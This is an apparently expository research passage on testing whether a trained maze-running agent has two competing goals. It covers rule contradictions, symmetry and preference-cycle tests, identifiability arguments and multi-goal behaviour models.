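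Yavuz found a related problem in larger networks. Three language models answered two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose intermediate step is Simba and whose answer is Scar. Yavuz copied the activity of 12 selected neurons from a run on a simpler question whose answer was Simba, which usually made the model prefer Simba to Scar. Across all the questions and models, the full group of neurons reversed the preference in 28 cases. In 17 of them, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it alone.

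Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz calls this result exploratory because the dividing line between the two sets of cases was chosen after some of the data had been seen. If the result also holds for agents, separate groups of neurons that can each change the action will be most common when the agent is nearly tied between actions, which is also when extracted rules tend to conflict. Finding two such groups at a near-tie would therefore be weak evidence that the agent has two goals.

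### A procedure with control agents

The following procedure combines these tests:

1. For each pair of conflicting rules, find the overlap, exclude impossible situations, and compare its size with the rules' errors on the same records.
2. Run the network throughout the overlap. Cover every situation if there are few enough, and otherwise sample from all parts of the overlap, including those the agent rarely visits. Record the probabilities of all actions, and vary the memory if the agent has one.
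3. Refine the rules with the new records, narrower ranges and any missing features, including comparisons such as "nearer than".
4. Repeat the extraction on the same network with new seeds, settings and rule formats, and note which contradictions return in the same situations.
5. Run the whole procedure on control agents whose goals are known.

Step 2 relies on querying the network with new inputs, an advantage that the builders of expert systems did not have. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used such queries to build a decision tree. *CFIRE* (2025) presents a method that combines explanations of single cases into general rules, which can overlap. The paper suggests querying the network for more data and giving rules a certainty score where they conflict.

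Coppens and colleagues took a precaution that is useful for step 3. When they refitted a rule to situations where it had disagreed with the network, they also included situations where it had agreed. Otherwise, the new rules might fit the exceptions but no longer match the network's usual behaviour.

Step 5 needs at least two kinds of control agent. For the mouse, a one-goal control could be trained to reach cheese in random places, so that going to the corner earns nothing. For a two-goal control, a researcher could train one network to reach the cheese and another to reach the corner, then use a hidden switch to select one at the start of each episode. A single network trained to imitate this pair would resemble the agent under study more closely. The agent that walks to the nearer target is a useful third control because it visits two places for one reward.

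An untrained network would be a poor substitute for these controls. In another of Yavuz's experiments, switching off 12 selected neurons weakened a model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while switching off 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Giving the selected neurons the activity they had on other questions also had almost no effect, so there was no sign that they held information about the question. The comparison with random neurons had suggested otherwise because the random neurons were too different from the selected ones. A good control for the mouse should have the same network design, mazes and amount of training, and differ only in its goals.

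The rule bases should also be similar in size, because a larger one has more pairs of rules that could contradict each other. A mismatch in size can be misleading. In Mahale's study, claims based on real circuits disagreed more often than claims based on random ones when all sizes were combined (73.2% against 67.7%), but less often among circuits of the same size (27.5% against 42.3%).

The controls show how strongly a surviving contradiction supports the conclusion that an agent has two goals. Suppose contradictions survive the first four steps in 6 of 20 one-goal agents and 15 of 20 two-goal agents. A surviving contradiction is then 2.5 times as likely in a two-goal agent as in a one-goal agent. A researcher who initially thought the mouse had a 20% chance of having two goals should raise that estimate to about 38% after finding one. If contradictions survive equally often in both groups,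 finding one in the mouse should not change the estimate.

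## Testing for consistency across related situations

A network without memory or randomness always takes the same action in a given situation, but it can still treat two situations differently when it should treat them alike. For example, the mouse might go straight to cheese above it, but wander off when a researcher rotates the maze by 90° so that the cheese is to the right. Rules describing the two cases can both be perfectly accurate. Because they never apply to the same situation, checking the rule base for contradictions will not reveal the inconsistency.

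One way to find inconsistencies is to change a situation in a known way and see whether the agent's action changes to match. Another is to offer the agent pairs of targets and see whether its choices fit a single order of preference.

### Turning the maze

Software testers call a rule such as "turn the maze, and the move should turn too" a *metamorphic relation*. It lets them test a program without knowing the right output for any single input. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) gives the example of a program that adds two numbers: whatever the sum is, the inputs (a, b) and (b, a) must give the same one. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, define a relation for a program P as

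r_in(x, y) ⟹ r_out(P(x), P(y)) for all inputs x and y.

For the mouse, r_in holds if maze y is maze x rotated 90° clockwise, and r_out holds if the move is rotated the same way, for example from up to right.

A violation shows that something is wrong, but a pass proves little. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese passes every rotation.

The assumed relation between the situations must also hold. In chess, the castling rules are not symmetrical from left to right, so a position with castling rights is not equivalent to its mirror image. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which tested language models on mirrored chess positions, had to remove castling rights in 349 of 500 pairs, and those pairs were then only approximately equivalent.

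The particular relations an agent violates can be informative. The table assumes that each maze has only one route between any two places, and that "top-right corner" means the top right of the picture, even after the maze is rotated.

| Mouse | Quarter turn | Left-right reflection | Reflection that swaps up with right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads for the cheese | passes | passes | passes |
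| Always heads for the top-right corner | fails | fails | passes |
| Heads for cheese within five steps, otherwise for the corner | fails | fails | passes |
| Follows the right-hand wall | passes | fails | fails |

The mouse with one wrong goal and the mouse that switches between two places get identical results, so these relations cannot distinguish between them. The wall-following mouse fails two of the tests even though it tracks neither place.

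### How LEGIBLE works

Tappler and colleagues built a testing method called LEGIBLE on metamorphic relations. They describe it as the first use of such relations in reinforcement learning, although Gross and colleagues cite tests of this kind on policies from 2022. LEGIBLE has three stages:

1. *Mining.* The agent plays 600 episodes. For each action, a rule-learning program searches for *positive rules*, which describe when the agent takes the action, and separately for *negative rules*, which describe when the agent rates that action lowest. The search favours features that strongly influence the agent's decisions. LEGIBLE then discards every rule with an accuracy below 0.9 or a coverage below 0.01.
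2. *Generalization.* The researchers write down the symmetries of the environment, and LEGIBLE applies them to each rule. In PAC-Man, "avoid north if there is a wall to the north" yields matching rules for east, south and west. In the driving environments, a rule about one nearby vehicle yields rules about the others, and a rule for changing to the left lane yields one for changing to the right.
3. *Enforcement.* The agent plays again while LEGIBLE enforces one mined rule and its generalized versions. If the average reward rises significantly, the agent has a *weakness*: it acted sensibly in one situation but not in all the related ones.

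During enforcement, several rules may apply at once. If all the positive rules that apply name the same action, the agent takes it. If there are none, or if they name different actions, LEGIBLE blocks the actions that negative rules forbid, and the agent takes the remaining action it rates highest. If every action is blocked, the agent picks one at random.

This procedure suits a controller, but it hides the contradictions that matter here. Conflicting positive rules cancel out, and the controller follows a positive rule that conflicts with no other positive rule, even if a negative rule forbids the same action. The algorithm returns only the average reward and its standard error, but it could easily log each conflict as well.

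Some of those conflicts would come from the generalization. Turning the rule "go north when the way north is open" gives "go east when the way east is open", and the two rules would conflict at any junction open in both directions. The useful comparison is between a turned rule and the rules mined from the agent's behaviour. If the turned rule sends the agent east in situations where a mined rule sends it south, an ordinary contradiction check can detect the broken symmetry. LEGIBLE does not make this comparison.

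### Results in eleven environments

Tappler and colleagues trained five agents in each of six PAC-Man levels and five driving environments. They compared LEGIBLE with random rules that were similar to the mined rules in length and conditions but ignored the symmetries. The percentages below are the shares of rule sets that revealed a weakness. The last three columns give the average reward for the agents alone, the agents guided by a selection of the helpful rule sets, and agents trained twice as long.

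| Environment | LEGIBLE | Random rules | Agent alone | With rules | Twice the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Man, small | 13% | 1% | 1,023.6 | 1,268.9 | 1,018.4 |
| Small, no capsules | 11% | 3% | 450.6 | 635.7 | 447.9 |
| Medium | 8% | 4% | 1,339.6 | 1,601.1 | 1,371.4 |
| Medium, no capsules | 9% | 0% | 840.9 | 1,050.2 | 789.4 |
| Original size | 16% | 0% | 1,590.5 | 2,013.6 | 1,552.4 |
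| Original, no capsules | 14% | 3% | 784.8 | 1,194.8 | 796.4 |
| Highway | 5% | 14% | 41.7 | 110.4 | 68.9 |
| Highway, fast version | 12% | 20% | 48.1 | 193.8 | 74.3 |
| Merging | 16% | 24% | 23.8 | 28.7 | 25.6 |
| Intersection | 12% | 0% | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| Roundabout | 11% | 6% | 361.0 | 777.2 | 499.0 |

LEGIBLE found weaknesses in 5% to 16% of its tests. The paper's text gives the range as 5% to 24%, but in its tables 24% is the result for random rules in the merging environment. The lowest figure, 5% in the highway environment, is hard to distinguish from chance because Tappler and colleagues counted a gain as significant at the 0.05 level, which up to 5% of rule sets with no effect would pass.

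Random rules found more weaknesses than LEGIBLE in the two highway driving environments and the merging one. Tappler and colleagues suggest that the relations may not fit these environments well, or that the agents generalize well but have other faults. The simulator's documentation gives some support to the first explanation. Farama's *Highway* and Farama's *Merge* list a default bonus of 0.1 for driving in the right-hand lane, so left and right are not equivalent. The default bonus is 0 in Farama's *Roundabout*, where LEGIBLE did better than random rules. But Tappler and colleagues do not report their reward settings, so they may have changed the defaults.

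The guided agents earned about 20% to 52% more reward in PAC-Man and 10% to 303% more in driving. (The 303% is implied by the table's results for the fast highway, but the figure in the text is 274%.) Doubling the training barely changed the PAC-Man scores and helped less than the rules in every environment.

### Rules that the agent did not extend

Some of these weaknesses arise because the agent learned a good rule but failed to extend it to every case where it applies, not because it has a second goal. In two PAC-Man levels, enforcing one simple rule in all four directions raised the reward. For north, the rule is not to go north if there is a wall to the north and the nearest pellet is elsewhere. In the original-sized level, the agent had learned versions of this rule for south and west, but with four to six conditions instead of two. Walking into a wall wastes a step whatever the agent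 is trying to reach, so a second goal would not explain the mistake.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found similar lapses in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than people do. If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. The engine rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Among 200,000 artificial positions of this kind, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In each violation, at least one of the two ratings must be wrong, but the test doesn't show which. Giving the engine eight times as much search cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The ratings all predict the result of the game, so these errors don't require a second goal.

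Most broken symmetries are probably of this kind, since the ones researchers have explained in detail are. If the mouse instead breaks the symmetry because it has a rival goal of reaching the corner, its wrong moves will lead there in maze after maze, whereas wrong moves from an unextended rule should lead nowhere in particular. A researcher can check by letting the mouse keep running after each violation and recording where it ends up. Retraining the mouse on turned mazes would not distinguish the two explanations, because more varied training can also correct a wrong goal, as it did in CoinRun.

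### Offering pairs of targets

The other test puts two targets in a maze, equally far from the mouse, and records which one the mouse reaches first. Three targets, A, B and C, give three pairs to test. The result is a *cycle* if the mouse prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

No fixed values for the targets can explain a cycle, in which the mouse chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Suppose the mouse always goes to the target with the higher value v. Its choices then imply v(A) > v(B), v(B) > v(C) and v(C) > v(A), and therefore v(A) > v(A), which is impossible. The same argument works for a mouse that sometimes errs, as long as it chooses the more valuable target more than half the time.

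A rule-base check would miss the cycle formed by "if A and B are present, go to A", "if B and C are present, go to B", and "if A and C are present, go to C". No two of these rules ever apply to the same maze, so they are consistent.

The distances to the targets have to be equal because a longer delay can make a target less valuable, which could produce a cycle by itself. The targets should also swap places between trials. Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025) did this in *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* when they offered mice and monkeys pairs of drinks, in case an animal favoured one side.

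The agent must also be able to see both targets. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It generally chose the gem, apparently putting colour ahead of shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) later showed that shrinking the image for the network had made lines invisible about half the time and gems about 20% of the time. The agent may therefore have chosen the gem partly because it sometimes couldn't see the line.

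### Separating a stable cycle from noise

Three options A, B and C form three pairs, and choosing one option from each pair gives 2³ = 8 possible patterns. Six are consistent orders and two are cycles (A over B over C over A, and the reverse). An animal that chooses at random therefore produces a cycle in a quarter of triples. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* uses this baseline for fish and counts females as choosing consistently only if more than three quarters of triples are ordered.

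Repeating each pair lowers this rate only if we require a clear majority in all three pairs. A simple majority doesn't help, because a random chooser's majority in each pair is still equally likely to go either way. The table shows how well requiring a clear majority works when the agent has a real cycle and makes the preferred choice in each pair 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

| Trials per pair | Wins required in each pair | False alarms, at most | Detects 70% cycle | Detects 80% cycle | Detects 90% cycle |
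|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1% | 0.3% | 5% | 40% |
| 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 7% | 52% | 97% |
| 50 | 33 | 1.6% | 48% | 98% | over 99% |
| 100 | 61 | 1.8% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

The false-alarm column covers every agent with a fixed order of preference. Such an agent produces a cycle only if it chooses against its order in at least one pair, which is most likely when it is indifferent between those two targets.

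About 50 trials per pair is a sensible minimum for maze agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object first in about 20% of mazes, just because it was on the way. Even an agent with a complete preference will therefore reach its preferred object first in only about 80% of mazes. Researchers who test many targets also need to use new mazes to retest any cycle they find. Ten targets make 120 triples, and at 50 trials per pair, about two of these could look like cycles by chance.

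Cycles reported so far look mostly like noise. When mice chose between drinks that were nearly alike, Pfefferle and colleagues found cycles in 31.8% of triples, not far above the 25% expected from random choice. They found none when the drinks were clearly different. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each one on 11 pairs of objects, in 1,000 mazes per pair. One agent slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan, but its preferences were so close to even that the researchers attributed the cycle to chance. Brown and Young could predict their agents' choices from fixed scores, which also suggests that strong cycles are uncommon.

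### Agents that switch between rankings

An agent can also produce a real cycle in its majority choices if it has a consistent ranking on each trial but changes rankings between trials. For example, a mouse that uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time.

There is a limit to how strong such a cycle can be. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so for any mixture of rankings

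P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

If an agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A 80% of the time each, the three proportions add up to 2.4, which no mixture of transitive rankings can produce. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies an equivalent test to people who chose 15 times between each pair of five items. Studies that ignore variation in repeated choices can mislabel people, which is why Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, reclassified that study's participants.

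The test for cycles would miss an agent that switches at random between two goals. Suppose a mouse has two goals, each with its own ranking of the targets, and follows one on 60% of trials and the other on 40%, whatever targets are present. The majority choice in every pair will match the more frequent ranking, so there will be no cycle. Switching between rankings in this way can produce a cycle only if there are at least three of them.

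### Values that depend on the alternatives

Defenders of a cyclic agent can reply that a target's value may depend on what else is on offer. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* describes a foraging model in which an animal that gets food as fast as possible still chooses in cycles. The current options affect its choice because they may or may not be available later. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* points out that value also depends on the chooser's condition, since food is worth more to a hungry animal.

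This reply is sound, but it can explain any set of choices if the values are free to change with every pair. It becomes testable when researchers specify what the agent can infer from the alternatives. With a simulated mouse, they can end each episode when the mouse reaches its first target, so that the other target has no future use, and clear the network's memory before every trial. If a cycle disappears under these conditions, it probably came from the agent's expectations or its state. If it persists, it might still be a habit from training, where the presence of one target may have predicted something about another.

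Even a persistent cycle may have a simple source. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces a worm's irrational choices between smells to effects within single sensory neurons. A crude way of comparing targets is also enough to create a cycle in a network. Suppose targets A, B and C score 3, 2 and 1 for yellowness, and 1, 2 and 3 for size. The mouse goes to the yellower target if their yellowness scores differ by at least 2, and otherwise to the larger one. It will always choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. These choices fit a mouse with two goals, reaching yellow things and reaching large things, as well as they fit a mouse with a single clumsy method of judging targets.

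## When a conflict is evidence of more than one goal

If the contradiction between the mouse's cheese rule and its corner rule passes all the earlier checks, the conflict is in the policy. However, a second goal is only one of at least five possible causes.

### Five explanations for one conflict

| Explanation | Why the mouse sometimes goes to the corner | What a test should show |
|---|---|---|
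| One goal with a trade-off | Its training rewarded both places | Its choice shifts predictably as distances or rewards change |
| One goal pursued through subgoals | The corner helps it get the cheese, for example because a key is there | It stops going there when the corner no longer helps |
| A false belief | It expects to find cheese in the corner | It turns back when it can see that the corner is empty |
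| Poor planning | It fails to work out the route to the cheese | It makes more mistakes in harder mazes, and they lead nowhere in particular |
| Competing goals | Reaching the corner is a goal in its own right | It goes to an empty corner even in easy mazes with the cheese in view |

The agent that walks to the nearer target shows a trade-off. A *belief* here means anything in the network that works as a prediction of what the agent's moves will lead to.

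Real agents may not follow these predictions neatly. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested sometimes fetched a key it no longer needed, so a subgoal can outlast its purpose and look like a weak second goal. False beliefs can also persist. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) models an agent that fits a picture of the world to its experience and chooses the best action according to that picture. If the agent cannot represent the true picture, it may settle on a false one and keep acting on it. Imperfect memory is another possible cause. *More Than Irrational* (2025) uses it to explain some apparently irrational behaviour, and a mouse that forgot where it saw the cheese might well head for the corner.

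A belief can also make no difference in training and then change the agent's choice in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It knows that A succeeds in 40% of ordinary patients and B in 60%. It then has to treat patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds fixed. At least two models of the disease fit everything seen so far. Under one, B will succeed in 80% of the new patients and A in 20%. Under the other, A will succeed in 80% and B in 40%.

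An AI whose only goal is to treat patients successfully could therefore choose either treatment. A different belief would be enough to explain a switch from B to A, so the switch alone would not show that the AI had a second goal. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when past behaviour rules out a choice in a new situation like this one, assuming that the agent is competent and acts optimally on its beliefs. In this example, past behaviour rules out neither treatment.

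### Splitting behaviour into goals and planning

There is a more general reason why behaviour alone cannot decide between the explanations. Take a mouse without memory or randomness, and let π(s) be its move in situation s. Now define a reward that pays the mouse for doing whatever it does:

R_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

The mouse earns the maximum reward at every step, so its policy is optimal for R_π. This is true whether the mouse heads for the cheese, switches between two places, or runs in circles.

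In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) build a broader argument on this idea. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

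They prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Three extreme pairs show what this means for the mouse:

- The mouse wants nothing, and its planner just produces its usual moves.
- The mouse wants to make exactly the moves it makes, and it always picks the best one.
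- The mouse wants to avoid exactly those moves, and it always picks the worst one.

The mouse's behavior also doesn't determine how many goals it has. A mouse that seems to have two goals can also be described as a perfect planner with the single reward R_π, and there could be a second goal that the planner ignores when the mouse seems to have only one. Watching the mouse for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows its move in every situation.

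### Whether simplicity can decide

The extreme pairs look contrived, so it is tempting to reject them and choose the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which is known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*. Their argument has five steps:

1. Any compatible pair produces the policy when the planner is applied to the reward. The shortest program for the policy is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair.
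2. A few extra instructions turn a program for the policy into a program for any of the three extreme pairs.
3. The extreme pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few instructions. A mouse that wants cheese and plans well is therefore about as simple as a mouse that hates cheese and plans as badly as possible.
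5. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex than the extreme ones.

The first four steps follow if the programming language can express these operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann present the fifth as a conjecture and support it with evidence about people. Describing human biases precisely takes a lot of information, people disagree about which choices are irrational, and nobody has found a simple way to separate human preferences from human mistakes.

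The fifth step is the weakest. A reasonable pair can be complicated and still be the simplest one available. Suppose the mouse takes the shortest route to the cheese in a million different situations. Listing its moves would take about two million bits, since each choice among four moves takes two bits. A program that finds the shortest route would be far shorter. The "mouse that wants nothing" pair can be as short only if its planner contains the same route-finding program, with the cheese as its destination, in which case the goal has moved into the planner and the reward is set to zero.

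The argument may also prove too much, because a similar one could be made about physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions. Someone could instead treat the whole history of the universe as the initial condition and add a law that does nothing, but few people would conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

These objections weaken the fifth step but do not make simplicity a reliable guide. The reasonable pair may be only a few instructions shorter than an extreme one, a difference that depends on the programming language. No general method can find the shortest program. If the network contains nothing like a separate planner and reward, even the shortest program for its policy may provide no evidence about its goals.

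### Assumptions and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding *normative assumptions* about what the agent is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions have to come from outside the observations. A common one is that the agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the assumptions used in two fields that infer rewards from choices. Choices alone do not determine an agent's rewards, its beliefs and how much it values the future together, so researchers must restrict some of these in advance. A model with a wrong restriction can fit every choice and still give the wrong rewards. Some of its predictions about new conditions still hold, but others fail.

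Experiments become informative again under suitable assumptions. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an experimenter builds walls in a maze to find out which squares an agent values. Even the best single maze left large errors in the estimated rewards. Watching an optimal agent in many mazes can remove this kind of ambiguity, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it may not help when the agent's planning is flawed in unknown ways. Researchers with an accurate model of those flaws can estimate the flaws too. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) does this for agents that attend to only some of the objects around them, including in driving scenarios.

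Researchers who study a trained network also have evidence that is hard to get about people. They know what the training rewarded, they can train more agents in the same way, and they can change the network's internal activity. Suppose two networks each control a mouse, and the mice always move alike, but one network looks up moves in a table and the other plans a route to the cheese. If a researcher alters the part of the planning network that represents the cheese's position, its mouse should head for the new position, whereas the lookup network has no such part to alter.

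Evidence from inside a network still needs interpretation, because no part of the network is labelled "goal". Researchers have to decide in advance what a part must do to count as a goal.

### The mountain race

An agent can also behave inconsistently because it does not anticipate its own later choices. Karwowski and Douglas (2026), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, study agents that choose actions according to how often those actions led to success in recorded data. They call an agent *incoherent* to the extent that its choices do not match the results those choices would produce, given how it will act later.

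In one example, an agent runs a race in the mountains. It first chooses between a ridge and a forest, and each path then forks. One branch on the ridge leads to a fast finish and the other to a chasm. Both branches in the forest lead to a slow finish. A fast finish always counts as a success, a slow finish counts with probability 3/4, and falling into the chasm never counts.

Suppose the recorded runners chose at random at every fork. Half of those on the ridge succeeded, compared with three-quarters of those in the forest. The agent uses these figures, so it chooses the ridge with a probability of

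(1/2) / (1/2 + 3/4) = 40%.

But if the agent takes the ridge, it never takes the branch to the chasm, because no recorded runner succeeded that way. So its true chance of success on the ridge is 100%. It underrates the ridge because it relies on the random choices of earlier runners instead of its own.

This agent only ever chose actions that correlated with success, but rules extracted from it could easily suggest that a goal of safety competes with a goal of speed. At the start it usually prefers the slow, safe path, but on the ridge it always takes the fast branch.

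Retraining the agent on its own actions corrects the mistake. Each further round multiplies the odds of choosing the ridge by 4/3, so the probability rises from 40% after the first round to 47% after the second and about 90% after the tenth. Karwowski and Douglas prove that such retraining never lowers the average reward. It also converges to an optimal policy if every action had a nonzero probability at the start.

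A coherent agent is not necessarily optimal. If the agent knew its true chance of success on each path and chose paths in proportion to those chances, it would take the ridge 57% of the time. This counts as coherent under one version of the definition, but the agent would succeed in only 89% of races. It would succeed in all of them if it always took the ridge.

In 140 small, randomly chosen environments, Karwowski and Douglas retrained agents four times and found that coherence rose with reward, with an average correlation of 0.978. They did not test neural networks, so it is unclear how many conflicts in larger agents come from insufficient training.

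A researcher could apply the same procedure to the mouse by retraining it on its own actions in the original training mazes and checking whether the conflict fades. If the cheese was always in the corner in those mazes, a goal of reaching the corner would not reduce reward and should remain after retraining. A second goal that did reduce reward might fade along with the incoherence, so even if the conflict disappeared, the mouse might have had a second goal before retraining.

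### The case against measuring goals

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is directed towards a goal. One reason is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or cheese within a certain time. The mouse's goal might also depend on the world around it. A mouse that detects only yellow things can still be searching for cheese, although nothing in its network represents cheese as such.

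Rajcic and Søgaard also object to looking for goals inside networks, because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. To demonstrate this, they trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but the points came from different distributions. They then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Once there was enough data for a reliable result, these classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not directly encode goals.

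This test is too simple to support such a broad conclusion. The networks sorted points and did not act, so they had no goals in the sense of outcomes that an agent reliably brings about. Raw weights are also poor evidence, because in a network with hidden neurons, reordering the neurons rearranges the weights without changing what the network does. A more direct test would run each network on points from both tasks and see which task's points it sorts better. That should identify the task unless the same dividing line works for both.

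Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers may have caused the failure, although both a linear and a non-linear type failed. Their test was also harder in one respect than the one needed for the mouse, because it required hundreds of separately trained networks to share a code for each task. Competing goals require only two distinguishable mechanisms in one network.

The problem of detail is more serious, but experiments can make it manageable. Researchers can replace the cheese with a yellow block, or move it after the mouse has set off, and see whether the mouse still goes to the same place. Experiments can't exclude every alternative description of a goal, but they can exclude the ones that would matter in the situations where people plan to use the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that measures of goal-directedness may be useful if researchers state their assumptions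 and use the measures in appropriate settings.

### Whether people can recognise a goal

A user study gives good reason to distrust a reader's confidence that two contradictory rules reveal two goals. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward. One agent earned reward for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for surviving. The fourth lost reward for every moment it stayed alive, so its goal was to lose a life quickly.

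The researchers showed 100 participants explanations of the agents' decisions and asked them which of the four goals each agent had. Each participant answered four questions for each of four types of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent's decisions in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
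| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

Participants did better with the two explanations that extended beyond the next action than with the two that covered only that action. But the forecast's advantage came almost entirely from the agent that was trying to lose a life, which participants identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so they only had to notice the minus sign to identify it. With the video, accuracy ranged from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating energy pills and ghosts.

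Participants were often overconfident. When they saw a description of the next action and felt very confident, they were right only 20.8% of the time. Their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not predict their accuracy either.

The study had only four questions per explanation, some participants found the explanations confusing, and the agents sometimes played badly. None of the explanations was a set of rules. On the other hand, every agent had a single reward, and the participants could choose from a list. Without a list, judging whether an agent has one goal or two is probably harder.

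Rules that give the action for a single situation resemble the explanations that did worst, so researchers should test how well people interpret extracted rules before relying on those interpretations. They could mix rule bases from control agents known to have one or two goals, hide the labels, and measure how often readers correctly identify the number of goals.

### Criteria for competing goals

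Four criteria together would support a verdict of competing goals:

1. The agent pursues each target competently when the other is absent.
2. The choice between the targets depends on features that are irrelevant to the trained reward.
3. Researchers can alter each pursuit separately.
4. A model with two goals and a switch predicts new cases better than a one-goal model of similar complexity.

To test the first criterion, competence, a researcher removes the cheese and checks whether the mouse takes a short route to the corner, then puts cheese in various other places and checks whether the mouse takes a short route to the cheese. A mouse that only follows the right-hand wall may reach both targets, but usually by a long route. This test should also reveal poor planning, unless the mouse plans well with one target and badly with two.

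The second criterion, that the choice depends on an irrelevant feature, helps distinguish conflicting goals from trade-offs. A choice that depends on distance may come from a single goal, as with the agent that walks to the nearer target. But a trade-off is a poor explanation if the mouse goes to the corner when the walls are blue and to the cheese when they are grey, and wall colour never affected its reward. The colour must also have been unrelated to the cheese's location during training, or the mouse may have learned that blue walls mean cheese in the corner.

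An agent that fails the second criterion may still have more than one goal. The mouse that heads for cheese when it is within five steps and for the corner otherwise may have two goals, even though its choice depends only on distance.

The most direct way to test the third criterion, that each pursuit can be changed separately, is to intervene on each in turn and check that the other stays intact. Further training might also work, but it can change many parts of the network at once. Even if the pursuits separate cleanly, one could still be a subgoal of the other, because a network could have one part for fetching a key and another for reaching the cheese.

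Researchers already fit models with several goals, and a switch between them, to recorded behaviour. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, tested such a method on a simulated agent whose two goals they knew. The agent set off for one corner of a 5 × 5 grid, and each time it hit a barrier it had a 30% chance of switching between that goal and returning to its starting point. A model with two goals predicted unseen journeys better than a model with one. Adding a second goal can therefore improve the method's predictions when the agent has two, but this test does not show how the method would perform on an agent with one goal.

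In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) fitted models with one to six goals to two sets of recordings, one of thirsty mice in a real labyrinth and one of robot arms that people controlled remotely. The percentages below, converted from the published scores, are the typical probability that each model assigned to the action actually taken in recordings not used for fitting.

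| Goals in the model | Mice in the labyrinth | Robot arms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 8% |
| 2 | 47% | 16% |
| 3 | 52% | 24% |
| 4 | 56% | 31% |
| 5 | 58% | 38% |
| 6 | 59% | 44% |

Every added goal improved the predictions, so we cannot tell how many goals there are from better prediction alone. For the mice, Sheng and colleagues settled on three goals, which they interpreted as seeking water, going home and exploring. They chose four for the robot arms because more goals split the recordings into pieces too short to interpret.

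Part of the improvement may come from the model's design, because in the labyrinth the switch that selects a goal received the mouse's current action as an input. A model could learn one "goal" for each of the four possible actions and have the switch select the one that matched its input. It would then appear to predict almost perfectly without having found any real goals. A fair test should give the switch only information from before the move.

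The comparison should also be fair to the one-goal model, which has fewer adjustable numbers. Researchers could give it a more detailed reward or a larger memory until it has about as many as the two-goal model, or they could penalize each model for its complexity. Under the *Bayesian information criterion*, for example, an extra adjustable number improves a model's score only if it improves the fit by more than a threshold that grows with the amount of data. The new cases should include mazes where the two models predict different moves, since otherwise even a large test set may not show which model is better.

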